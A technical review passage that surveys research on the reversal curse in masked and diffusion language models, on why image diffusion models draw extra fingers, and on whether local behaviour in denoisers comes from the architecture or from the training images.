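Predicting the source was nearly sufficient for masked fine-tuning on Simple Reversal, but the masked language model succeeded reliably only when it practised predicting both entities. The ablation removed every prediction of the source, so it doesn't show whether a model must predict the source from the other entity specifically. The identity bridge experiment suggests that it need not, because the model practised predicting Alice from "Alice's husband" and never from "Bob", yet often named her as Bob's wife. Predicting the source is not always enough, though. Training the same model on "The name of Alice is Alice", which also makes her the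 answer, did not work.

### Why diffusion language models do better

A masked diffusion language model applies the same idea to writing text. In training, a random share of the tokens, from a few to all, are hidden, and the model restores them. To generate an answer, it starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

Masked training on "A is B" can produce the exercise "___ is B", where the model recovers A from B on its right. The reverse question, "B is ___", puts B on the left, so the ability to learn from both sides of a gap does not fully explain why masked training helps with reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how practice on the exercise could improve answers to the reverse question in a one-layer model.

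In that model, B adds α × Y to the score for A, where Y measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A and α is B's share of the attention from the blank. With the position encodings that most current language models use, a word's position affects α but not Y. If Y is 4 and B's share of attention is 0.5 in "___ is B" and 0.3 in "B is ___", B adds 2 to A's score in "___ is B" and 1.2 in "B is ___". Training on "___ is B" raises Y, so A's score goes up in both sentences. Training an autoregressive model on "A is B" instead raises a different number, which measures how strongly A counts as evidence for B.

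In one-layer experiments with forward data only, diffusion models answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions correctly, depending on text length, while comparable autoregressive models got 0%. The researchers then changed only the diffusion model's position encoding. On ten-token texts, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that makes Y depend on position, 43.1% with rotary encoding, the most common choice in large models, and 99.8% with an encoding that changes attention by a fixed amount for each step of distance. Since the training data and objective stayed the same, the repair depends on the architecture as well as the objective.

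The theory does not explain how a model learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", or what stops it from reversing statements that should not be reversed. It also covers only one layer, but a larger model showed the same tendency. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights, on one-way facts about parents and children, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer.

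Results on the controlled family corpus also suggest that diffusion models handle reversal better. A diffusion model trained on the corpus was about 4 percentage points more accurate on reverse questions than on forward ones, whereas autoregressive models were far less accurate on reverse questions than on forward ones. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* treats this comparison as qualitative only, because the procedure for training the diffusion model was not yet mature.

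He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that the curse can persist in diffusion models. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer one kind of question about them. It got 92.0% right on "Who is A's parent?" but 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?"

Direction does not explain all of that drop, because the model also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for B given A, as the training question did. Much of the difficulty therefore came from unfamiliar wording. He and colleagues also found that 27% of errors involved names the model had put together from fragments. Their repair hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts and exercises on inverse relations. When still taught only one wording of the question, the repaired model scored 49.8% on "Who is B's child?", a gain of three points.

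### One stored fact or two

Success on reverse questions does not show whether a model has linked the two directions. To look for such a link, Coda-Forno and colleagues took 20 facts and compared the activations a model uses to fill in the answer in the forward statement with those it uses in the reverse. The two sets were far apart under both kinds of masked training. Some distance is expected, because one set has to produce B and the other A. But if the model had stored a single fact, the two sets should still be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, and there was little sign of this.

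The activations for the two directions of a fact could be far apart and still be connected by a consistent rule. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the forward fact. They did the same for pairs of different facts, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked language model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same source.

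These results suggest that the models stored each direction as a separate entry. They had not merely learned that two names go together, since after learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The main limitation is that the probe was linear, so it would miss a more complicated rule for turning a fact into its reverse.

Editing experiments independently support this. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, changed facts in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream by adjusting weights in their early layers. After a forward edit, LLaDA gave the new answer to the edited statement 95.5% of the time, but its score on reverse questions barely moved, from 22.4% to 22.5%. When Guo and colleagues also wrote in the reverse fact, the reverse score rose to 42.0%, and it reached 63.2% when they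 fitted the edit to many partly hidden versions of the statement. Dream's reverse score went from 20.3% to 20.1% after the forward edit, and to 83.6% with the full method.

This result is consistent with the theory that forward training helps in reverse. Ordinary diffusion training sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, but the forward edit hid only B, so it taught the models to produce the new B from A and never A from the new B. The reverse score did not change, apparently for the same reason that accuracy fell to zero in the masking experiments.

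Guo and colleagues also traced how LLaDA retrieves a fact. The first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever name is visible, and the next eight layers use that mixture to look up the answer. The lookup therefore depends on the name, the phrasing and the direction of the question. This would help explain why He and colleagues' model had trouble with new wordings as well as reversed questions.

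### Building a link between the two directions

Wang and Sun built the link into the architecture. Their model, based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts concepts instead of tokens. It reads a person and a relation and learns to pick out the representation of the right person from those of others in the same batch of examples, so it needs no reversed copies or hidden words.

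To reduce the interference between similar names, Wang and Sun first widened the layers, which helped only a little. They got a much larger improvement from a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time, so that different names use different units. The memory layer had about as many effective weights as the wider layers it outperformed, so a simple lack of capacity cannot explain the interference. Adding the memory layer to a standard transformer did not help, so separating the representations of different people was useful only once each person had a consistent representation.

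The resulting model could use reversal in longer chains of reasoning. Wang and Sun trained it on thousands of facts such as "X equals 5" and "X plus Y equals Z", then asked it for values that took several steps to work out. It did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that had all the facts in their prompts. But the memory layer relies on a one-to-one match between names and things, which ordinary language does not guarantee.

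A standard transformer can also develop a two-way representation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained autoregressive models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. The data included every relation for half of the families but left out who everyone's mother and father were for the other half, so the models had to infer this from facts such as who was whose son.

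All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but their accuracy on the missing parents depended on weight decay. With a weight decay below 1.0, they consistently failed. At higher settings, some got almost every answer right and others still failed, even when only the random seed differed. The architecture and objective allowed both outcomes, and the optimization determined which one a model reached. A preference for small weights does not repair the curse by itself. In the one-layer network of Ma and colleagues, the same kind of preference produces the curse when the data contains only forward facts, whereas the data here also included 500 families whose relations ran in both directions.

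The successful models represented relations in a bilinear form. In this form, vectors s and o stand for two people, a matrix M stands for a relation, and sᵀMo is close to 1 if the relation holds and close to 0 if it does not. Swapping the people gives

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. If M represents "husband", Mᵀ therefore represents "wife", and the model does not need to store the marriage twice. For example, let Alice be (1, 0), let Bob be (0, 1), and let M have a 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. M then gives a score of 1 for Bob as Alice's husband, and Mᵀ gives a score of 1 for Alice as Bob's wife.

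Kim and colleagues fitted such matrices to the activations of one model that could reverse facts and one that could not. In the middle layers of the successful model, the matrices identified the right relative more than 95% of the time. For the failed model, accuracy stayed near one third, the level expected from ignoring who the question was about. Exchanging the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave one that identified wives, and multiplying the "husband" and "mother" matrices gave one that identified fathers.

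Kim and colleagues then edited single facts to give a woman a new husband. Models that could reverse facts usually also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father. The edit also worked in models with the reversal curse, but the related facts almost never changed. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices correlated strongly with how well edits spread to related facts (R² = 0.939). This correlation comes from small models trained on clean, artificial data, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models represent facts in this way.

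Training on identity sentences weakened the reversal curse, which was supposedly inherent, without adding any new facts. Edits to LLaDA and Dream suggest that, in these two models at least, correcting a fact in one direction does not correct it in the other, so a model that answers in both directions may still need each correction twice.

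## Extra fingers from training images that show only five

The reversal curse starts from a gap in the training data, because most text states a fact in only one order. The usual explanation for badly drawn hands is also missing data. Hands fill a small part of most photographs, take many poses, and are often partly hidden behind a cup or another hand, so a generator's training images would rarely show all five fingers clearly. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) listed this explanation and a related one, that hands are hard to draw because they have so many joints, and wrote that neither was conclusive.

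If this kind of data gap causes the extra fingers, a generator trained on large, clear pictures of whole hands should almost always draw hands with five fingers.

### Training on clear pictures of whole hands

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs from a public collection, in which 190 people open and close their fingers against a white background. The model drew sharp hands, but some had six to eight fingers and others had too few. The researchers labelled 130 of its pictures and found 40 with missing or extra fingers.

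Fu and colleagues measured the error rate more systematically. Their 5,050 pictures came partly from the same collection and showed both sides of the hand in varied lighting. They trained their face generator on these pictures for 80,000 steps with 256 images per step, or about 4,000 passes over the set. They generated 5,050 new hands at each setting. A classifier set aside the pictures that were too flawed for a finger count, and a second model counted the fingertips in the rest. On 500 pictures that people also checked, the classifier was over 96% accurate and the counter over 99%.

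About 11% to 16% of the generated hands had the wrong number of fingers, depending on the sampler (the procedure that removes the noise). The original sampler takes 1,000 small steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one. Faster samplers take fewer, larger steps and add no noise. A second-order sampler estimates each step more accurately than a first-order one. The last column of the table excludes pictures that were too flawed to count.

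| Sampler | Steps | Wrong count | Too flawed to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 12.95% | 18.06% | 15.8% |
| First-order | 100 | 14.55% | 10.63% | 16.3% |
| Second-order | 25 | 14.48% | 9.33% | 16.0% |
| Second-order | 50 | 15.99% | 7.22% | 17.2% |
| Second-order | 100 | 15.43% | 8.94% | 16.9% |
| Original | 1,000 | 10.75% | 2.39% | 11.0% |

With the fast samplers, more steps mostly produced fewer ruined pictures but more hands with the wrong number of fingers. Part of that increase occurs because some hands that had been too blurred to count became clear enough to be marked wrong. Among countable hands, the first-order sampler's error rate hardly changed between 25 and 100 steps, so the extra steps made the pictures clearer without correcting the number of fingers. The original sampler did best, but it differs from the others in both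 the number of steps and the added noise, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

A developer who relies on the standard image-quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), could miss the problem. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it closely tracked the share of ruined pictures but not the share with wrong counts. On the hand pictures, better FID scores even tended to go with more wrong counts. Counting also misses some errors, because a hand with two thumbs is marked correct as long as it has five fingertips.

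The training pictures had no small or hidden fingers, so those cannot explain these errors. A shortage of pictures still could, because there were only 5,050 and the starting model had learned only faces. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model with much broader pretraining, on the same hand pictures. Fewer than 1% of the pictures it generated were too flawed for the fingers to be counted, but about a third had the wrong number. Broad pretraining evidently did not make up for what the hand pictures lacked, and it may have added other errors.

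### Samples that fall between clusters

Aithal and colleagues propose that extra fingers come from mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster of similar training examples, and a model interpolates when its output falls between two clusters and resembles neither.

The explanation depends on the score, the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density at x. The score points towards more probable examples. A diffusion model learns it indirectly by learning to predict noise, since the score equals minus the predicted noise divided by the noise's standard deviation. Each denoising step uses the score to move the sample towards more probable pictures.

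Aithal and colleagues first studied the problem with single numbers instead of pictures. They drew 50,000 training points from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. About two in a billion draws from such a curve land more than six standard deviations from its centre, so the training set had essentially nothing between 1.3 and 1.7. They trained a diffusion model on these points and generated 100 million new ones, some of which fell in the empty regions between neighbouring clusters.

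The true score for this example is

s(x) = (m(x) − x) ÷ 0.05²,

where m(x) is the average of the three centres, weighted by how likely each cluster is to have produced x. At x = 1.49, the cluster at 1 has about 98% of the weight, so m(x) is 1.018 and the score is about −189, a strong push to the left. At x = 1.51, the cluster at 2 has 98% of the weight and the score is about +189. The push reverses completely within a distance of 0.02.

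A neural network tends to learn a smoother function than this. Suppose it spreads the reversal evenly between 1.4 and 1.6. The score at 1.49 is then only about −19, a tenth of what it should be. A sample still near the middle in the last denoising steps moves too little to reach either cluster.

Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score and found this kind of smoothing. When they ran the same sampling procedure with the true score instead of the network's, no samples landed between clusters, so the errors in this example come from the smoothing rather than from the sampling procedure alone. More training points, more denoising steps and a wider gap between clusters all made in-between samples rarer. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, such samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

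Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation by making the score smoother on purpose. They did this in one experiment by penalizing large weights and in another by training on fewer points, and in-between samples became more common both times. They also proved that at distance δ from a dense region, the model's density is at least

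C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the lowest density at the region's edge, S limits the size of the learned score and L is the fastest rate at which it changes. A smoother score has a smaller L, so the minimum density falls more slowly with distance. Some probability has to remain in the gap.

Bhosale and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalizes the learned score for changing too slowly. This reduced hallucinations by up to about 25% across their datasets. Errors in the learned score are less closely linked to hallucinations in hand pictures than in the simple example, accounting for 44% of the variation in how often hallucinations occurred.

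The preference for a smooth score is an inductive bias, but the harm it does depends partly on the amount of data. Extra points from the same three clusters help the network locate the edges of the gap, even though they add no new kind of example. More pictures of ordinary five-fingered hands might help in the same way. The experiments do not show whether the error rate would fall to zero or level off above it.

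Results for numbers on a line don't directly explain extra fingers, because averaging two pictures pixel by pixel gives a faint double exposure, whereas the extra fingers are sharp. To address this, Aithal and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, in which each shape appeared at most once. About 5% of the generated pictures contained two shapes of the same kind. Inside the network, pictures with a square at the top formed one group, pictures with a square at the bottom formed another, and pictures with both squares lay in between. Aithal and colleagues suggest that a six-fingered hand could similarly lie between two five-fingered hands whose fingers are in different places, but they did not map the network's representations of hands. A rival explanation is that the network draws each part of a picture based on its immediate surroundings, without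 taking the whole picture into account.

### Repairing the picture

Some repairs correct the generated image without changing the generator. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) describes HandRefiner and HandCraft, which repaint malformed hands using a template of a correct hand, which supplies the right number of fingers. A depth map made from the template records each point's distance from the camera and guides a second image model as it redraws that part of the image.

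Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *HandEval*, found a trade-off when they varied how strictly HandRefiner followed its guide. A setting of 0.4 gave realistic skin but badly distorted hands, while 0.7 gave better structure but less realistic skin. They used these faults to produce 24,066 pairs of good and bad hands without manual labelling, by running HandRefiner on photographs of real hands.

Another option is to discard bad pictures after they are generated. Aithal and colleagues noticed that the model's prediction of the final picture keeps changing late in generation when a sample is heading for a gap between clusters. Filtering out the hands whose predictions varied most removed 80% of the hands with the wrong number of fingers and kept 81% of the good ones. The same filter caught at least 95% of the errors in their simpler datasets.

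### Repairing the generator

Fu and colleagues trained the model to produce each hand together with a mask, a plain silhouette that separates the hand from its background. Their models had miscounted simple shapes much less often than fingers, so the researchers expected the silhouette to be easier to get right and to guide the detailed picture. With the second-order sampler and 50 steps, wrong counts fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, but FID worsened from 23.4 to 32.1. Wrong counts also fell at every other setting tested with the fast samplers. The model with masks trained for 120,000 steps instead of 80,000, so the extra training may account for part of the improvement.

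The method was less reliable when adapted to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Masks reduced wrong finger counts at 25 and 50 sampling steps but increased them at 100, from 36.3% to 41.5% with the first-order sampler. More pictures were also too flawed to count.

The simplest repair is to fine-tune on good pictures. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, compared this with training on labelled errors. They generated pictures of people using pose skeletons, and human annotators kept those with plausible anatomy. The researchers then made a bad copy of each picture by damaging one body part, for example by adding a finger, and leaving the rest almost unchanged, which gave them 10,652 pairs.

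Li and colleagues trained two generators on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which rewards a model when its denoising error on the good picture, relative to the bad one, is lower than the original model's. They tested the trained generators on 500 prompts covering gestures, contact between body parts, people holding objects and full-body poses. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether each picture had an obvious anatomical error anywhere on the body.

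| Further training | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Good pictures only | 39.1% | 82.0% |
| Pairs of separately generated pictures, ranked by a reward model | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Pairs that differ in one damaged part | 29.3% | 77.5% |
| The same pairs, with a modified objective | 28.9% | 76.4% |

Training on good pictures alone removed only a small part of the errors. Separately generated pictures differ in many ways, so the model cannot learn from a ranking whether the hand or something else, such as the lighting, made one better. The damaged copies isolate the error, and training on them worked much better. However, ordinary DPO lowered FLUX.1-dev's score for general image quality from 10.31 to 9.68. The modified objective gives the damaged region eleven times the weight of the rest of the picture and stops rewarding the model once the good picture is ahead by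 a set margin. It raised the quality score to 10.36 and kept the gain in anatomy.

The comparison favours the labelled pairs in one respect, because the good pictures came from a version of FLUX and the model may have had little new to learn from them. Human raters also saw the improvement, finding errors in 45.2% of the original FLUX.1-dev pictures and 26.8% of those made after the full repair. The repaired model often failed when the original had drawn a body part very badly. It could also draw a plausible hand that made the wrong gesture, for instance when the prompt asked for someone counting to five.

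Other researchers have labelled the mistakes that generators make on their own. Wang, Zhang and Zhang collected 37,554 pictures from four generators and had annotators mark malformed, missing and extra body parts. In the test set, hands accounted for 65% of the malformed parts. They trained a detector on these labels and used it to find faults in new pictures from SDXL. They then fine-tuned SDXL with the faults named in the captions, as in "weird hand", so that a user could ask for pictures without them.

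The improvement was modest. Fifteen people compared 200 pairs of pictures, each pair containing one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model. Both models had been told to avoid the named faults. The participants judged the original model's errors worse in 55% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's worse in 39%.

Wang, Peng and colleagues trained a scoring model on their pairs of good and bad hands, then fine-tuned SDXL to score higher on it. The average score for its hands rose from 2.31 to 3.66 out of 5. The accompanying user study is more convincing, because a model can learn to raise its score without drawing better hands. Participants chose the hands of the model trained with this feedback 56.9% of the time, those of a similar model trained without it 23.9%, and those of the original 19.2%.

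Labelled errors are expensive to collect, and a detector may need new ones when generators change. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on five datasets of errors in generated people, four of which have more than 30,000 training pictures each. They got better results from general vision-language models by dividing the task among specialized checks, such as one for malformed hands, and showing each a few labelled examples. A few hundred labels per type of error were enough. Without such help, vision-language models are poor at judging anatomy and often miscount fingers.

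### How good generated hands are in 2026

Image generators produce far fewer malformed body parts than they did in 2022. Wang, Zhang and Zhang ran their detector on pictures that several generators made from the same 255 prompts. It flagged an average of 9.98 malformed body parts per picture for Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and 0.45 for FLUX.1-dev, released in 2024. The average for real portraits was 0.11. Li and colleagues' human raters also found errors in 97.5% of SDXL's pictures, more than twice the share for FLUX.1-dev.

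Error rates depend heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues also tested FLUX.1-dev on 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dances and film stills, which they had not written to expose anatomical errors. By the automated judge's count, 22.3% of the pictures had an obvious error, about half the rate on the harder prompts.

Pictures with several people, or with hands holding things, remain difficult for image generators. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX complex prompts, based on real photographs, that specified how people and objects touched or overlapped. After excluding unreliable participants, they had 23 people's judgements of 600 pictures, and counted a picture as free of defects if most participants reported none. Only 18 pictures of people and hands passed, compared with 136 of objects and scenes. If the 600 pictures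 had the same mix of subjects as the full set of prompts, about 6% of the pictures of people and hands passed, and 45% of the rest.

Participants could report any defect, including an artificial look, which was a common complaint about Imagen, so the 6% figure does not mean that the other 94% of hands had the wrong number of fingers. Hu and colleagues name the generators but not their versions. The study shows that complex pictures of people still go wrong far more often than complex pictures of other things, but it does not show how often a particular 2026 model draws a sixth finger.

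*SalArt-VQA* (2026), which presents a dataset of visible errors in generated pictures, reports that the errors kept for the dataset most often appeared in hands and limbs. This finding shows where the remaining errors occur but doesn't measure how common they are. There is even less evidence about single hands in simple poses. The large drop in detected faults suggests that generators now draw most such hands correctly, but none of these studies reports a finger-error rate for a named 2026 generator.

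The improvement also cannot be traced to a particular change. FLUX.1-dev and SDXL differ in training method, architecture and data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these. Wang, Zhang and Zhang note that the leading generators mostly train on large proprietary datasets. Developers could have added more pictures of hands, removed bad ones, enlarged their networks or trained against a detector. A commercial service could also repair or discard bad pictures before users see them.

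Some developers check for this error. *Mage-Flow* (2026) presents a model for generating and editing images and includes a quality checklist that requires every visible hand to have "exactly five distinct fingers". Li and colleagues' experiment shows that training on labelled errors can reduce anatomical mistakes when the generator stays the same. Without published training methods, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement in commercial generators came from such training and how much from more or better pictures.

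## Whether the network or the images cause local errors

If a diffusion model draws each part of a picture only from its immediate surroundings, the shape of one finger does not depend on how many others there are. That could produce a sixth finger without mode interpolation. Several studies have found that small image generators work locally. Their conclusions differ on whether the architecture or the training images are responsible, and the cause affects what kind of repair is likely to help.

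### Why a perfect model would only copy

A diffusion model's training objective has an exact solution for any finite set of training pictures. Given a noisy picture y, the best guess at the clean one is a weighted average of all the training pictures, in which picture xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖y − a·xᵢ‖² ÷ 2v).

The noising process multiplies the original pixel values by a, which is less than 1, and adds random values with variance v. The term ‖y − a·xᵢ‖² sums the squared differences between the noisy picture y and the scaled training picture a·xᵢ over all pixels, so training pictures closer to the noisy one count for more.

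As the noise decreases, v shrinks and the nearest training picture takes almost all the weight. Each denoising step moves the sample towards that picture, which increases the picture's weight at the next step, until the sample is an exact copy of it.

Trained networks usually draw new pictures, so they must depart from this solution. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared four networks with the exact solution on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The networks stayed close to it at very low and very high noise levels but departed from it in between. Their departures were similar, even though two were transformers and two were mainly convolutional.

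### A patchwork of training pictures

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the departure to the architecture. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This design limits the network in two ways: each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels (locality), and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs (equivariance).

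Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys both limits. Its score, which determines how pixel x moves at each step, is

score(x) = Σ w(p) · (a·p₀ − y(x)) ÷ v.

The sum runs over every patch p of the right size, from any position in any training picture. Here p₀ is the patch's central pixel and y(x) is the current value of pixel x. The weight w(p) is proportional to exp(−‖y_N − a·p‖² ÷ 2v), where y_N is the neighbourhood of x, and the weights add to 1. Each pixel moves towards the centres of the training patches that look most like its surroundings. The exact solution has the same form but compares whole pictures.

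Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of the training pictures, while locality allows different parts of a new picture to come from different training pictures.

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of three by three pixels. If black is −1 and white is +1, the formula gives the white patch a weight of

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2aS ÷ v)),

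where S is the sum of the nine noisy values. With a = 0.8 and v = 0.36, the white patch gets 90% of the weight if S is 0.5 and 10% if S is −0.5. The sums vary across the noise, so some pixels turn white and others black. In the exact solution, S is the sum over the whole picture, so every pixel turns the same colour.

In a finished picture, each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, as do many other patterns, but a lone white pixel on black does not. The rule makes each small area plausible but does not constrain the picture as a whole.

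To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional networks on four datasets of small images and compared each network's output with the theory's prediction from the same starting noise. The predictions used one setting taken from the trained networks, the size of the neighbourhood at each stage, which shrank as the noise decreased. For the best-predicted network on each dataset, the median r² was about 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Some other networks scored as low as 0.89.

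Networks trained on pictures of clothes generated trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the theory also predicted these errors from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute them to excessive locality late in generation, when the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide. At that stage, whether a patch becomes a trouser leg does not depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. They regard wrong finger counts as the same kind of error, but all the examples from their own networks are of clothes.

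Many image generators also use self-attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on every other part and so breaks the theory's main assumption. When Kamb and Ganguli applied the theory to an existing network with self-attention, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on 100 pictures, still well above the 0.48 for the exact solution. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the patchwork the theory predicted into a coherent object.

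One of their results suggests that the images matter too. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it, so its output can depend on the whole input. The U-Net trained on faces made full use of each patch's position, whereas those trained on the other datasets did so only near the edges. Kamb and Ganguli suggest this is because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every face picture.

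### Locality from correlated pixels

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes mainly from the images. A U-Net can use the whole picture, and a transformer's attention is not built to favour nearby pixels, yet both come to rely mostly on small neighbourhoods. Niedoba and colleagues measured how strongly an output pixel in one network responded to small changes in each input pixel. In pictures 32 pixels wide, a 13-by-13 patch accounted for half of the total response at high noise, and a 3-by-3 patch accounted for half at low noise.

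Lukoianov and colleagues point out that the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, behaves in much the same way. It computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels, with weights that depend only on the noise level and on how pixels vary together in the training images.

Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The filter splits them into a shared part with variance 1.9 and a difference with variance 0.1, and keeps a fraction λ ÷ (λ + v) of each part, where λ is that part's variance. If the noise has variance 1, it keeps 66% of the shared part and 9% of the difference, which gives

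estimate of pixel 1 = 0.37 × pixel 1 + 0.28 × pixel 2.

If the noise variance is only 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04. A correlated neighbour helps less than it does under heavy noise because the pixel's own value is nearly enough. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the second would get no weight at any noise level. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to be strongly correlated, so the filter uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise decreases.

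On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer responded to their input in patterns that closely resembled the filter's. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns followed correlations such as those between the two eyes and were no longer simple neighbourhoods.

Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the architecture fixed. They added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 picture, which left the average picture unchanged but made the pixels along the W correlated. They then trained a U-Net from scratch. At lower noise levels, its response took the shape of the W and included pixels far from the one it was denoising, so the convolutional design evidently did not confine the network to nearby pixels.

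They used this finding to build their own denoiser. Like Kamb and Ganguli's, it computes a separate weighted average for each pixel, but it replaces the square neighbourhood with the pixels that matter most to the linear filter. It also compares each patch only with patches from the same position in the training pictures. The table shows how well different methods predicted the pictures generated by a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10.

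| Prediction | r² |
|---|---|
| Exact solution | −0.55 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.30 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' denoiser | 0.59 |
| Second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 |

The 0.30 is far below Kamb and Ganguli's own figures, but the two papers used different networks, and Lukoianov and colleagues refitted the neighbourhood sizes for their network. The ranking within the table is more informative than a comparison between the papers. The r² of Lukoianov and colleagues' own denoiser also depends on the cut-off for which pixels to include, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 in a separate test on CIFAR-10.

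The W experiment is good evidence that the images shape what a network relies on, but it does not show that the images alone produce locality. The exact solution comes from the same images and is not local, because its weights depend on every pixel. The linear filter is local partly because it can use only correlations between pairs of pixels, which is a restriction on the learner.

Lukoianov and colleagues offer a reason why networks depart from the exact solution. At low noise, the training examples cluster tightly around the training pictures, so the objective hardly constrains what a network does with other inputs, and its inductive bias determines the result. Their argument therefore still depends partly on the network, even if the images determine the shape of the neighbourhood.

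### The same faces, different networks

Levine and Weiss trained different U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces. Changing the number of pooling layers made the networks produce copies or distortions instead of new faces. Correlations between pixels cannot explain this change, because the training images were the same.

The size of the neighbourhood cannot explain everything either, because two changes that left it the same still altered the pictures. When Levine and Weiss reduced the number of channels, the features a network computes at each position, the faces lost their sharpness. They also changed the padding, the values that the network fills in beyond the picture's edge. Padding with zeros gives the network some information about where each pixel is. Circular padding, which joins opposite edges, removes that information, and facial features in the resulting pictures no longer appeared in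 their usual positions.

Levine and Weiss conclude that the architecture and the data interact, so the effect of one depends on the other. They prove this for some simple denoisers. A linear denoiser generates pictures from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training set, so it loses everything else about the training pictures. To check this, they trained a linear denoiser on faces, used it to generate a new dataset, and trained a second linear denoiser on that dataset. The two denoisers produced very similar pictures from the same noise.

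This result helps explain why counts can be hard to learn. Suppose a picture has three positions that can each be filled or empty. In one training set, the number of filled positions is always even, and the four possible pictures (none filled, or any two) are equally common. In another set, all eight combinations are equally common. In both sets, each position is filled half the time and any given pair is filled a quarter of the time. A linear denoiser would therefore learn the same thing from both, and it would not learn the rule about even numbers even if it were trained on more pictures from the first set.

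A more flexible denoiser could learn the rule from the same pictures. Levine and Weiss show that the output of a polynomial denoiser of degree d depends only on averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. With degree 3, these include the product of the values at all three positions, which averages 0 in the first set and 1/8 in the second. So whether the first set contains enough information to teach the rule depends on the denoiser.

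Locality is not necessary for drawing new pictures. Levine and Weiss also trained simple networks without the local structure of a U-Net, and varied the width of the hidden layer that all the information had to pass through. With 1,000 units in that layer, as many as there were training pictures, the network copied those pictures. With 500 or 100 units, it produced new faces but lost detail.

These experiments were small, and Levine and Weiss judged the faces by eye without counting errors. Changing the number of pooling layors also usually changes the number of weights, so it does not isolate the effect of neighbourhood size. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) tests only U-Nets because controlled comparisons between architectures are "delicate".

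### Generators built on attention

The face experiment shows little about large generators, because they train on far more than 1,000 images and many now use diffusion transformers, whose attention lets them use information from distant parts of a picture. Either difference could change the result.

In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion transformers on 10 to 100,000 pictures. Attention became more concentrated on nearby parts of the image as the number of pictures grew, so a shortage of training pictures does not explain this locality in these models.

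An and colleagues then restricted half of the attention layers to small windows, which reduced the gap between how well the models denoised training pictures and new ones. It also improved the quality of generated images with 10,000 training pictures, but with 100,000 the quality was about the same or slightly worse. Locality can thus come from the data or from the design, and reducing it to prevent extra limbs might make a model worse at handling new pictures.

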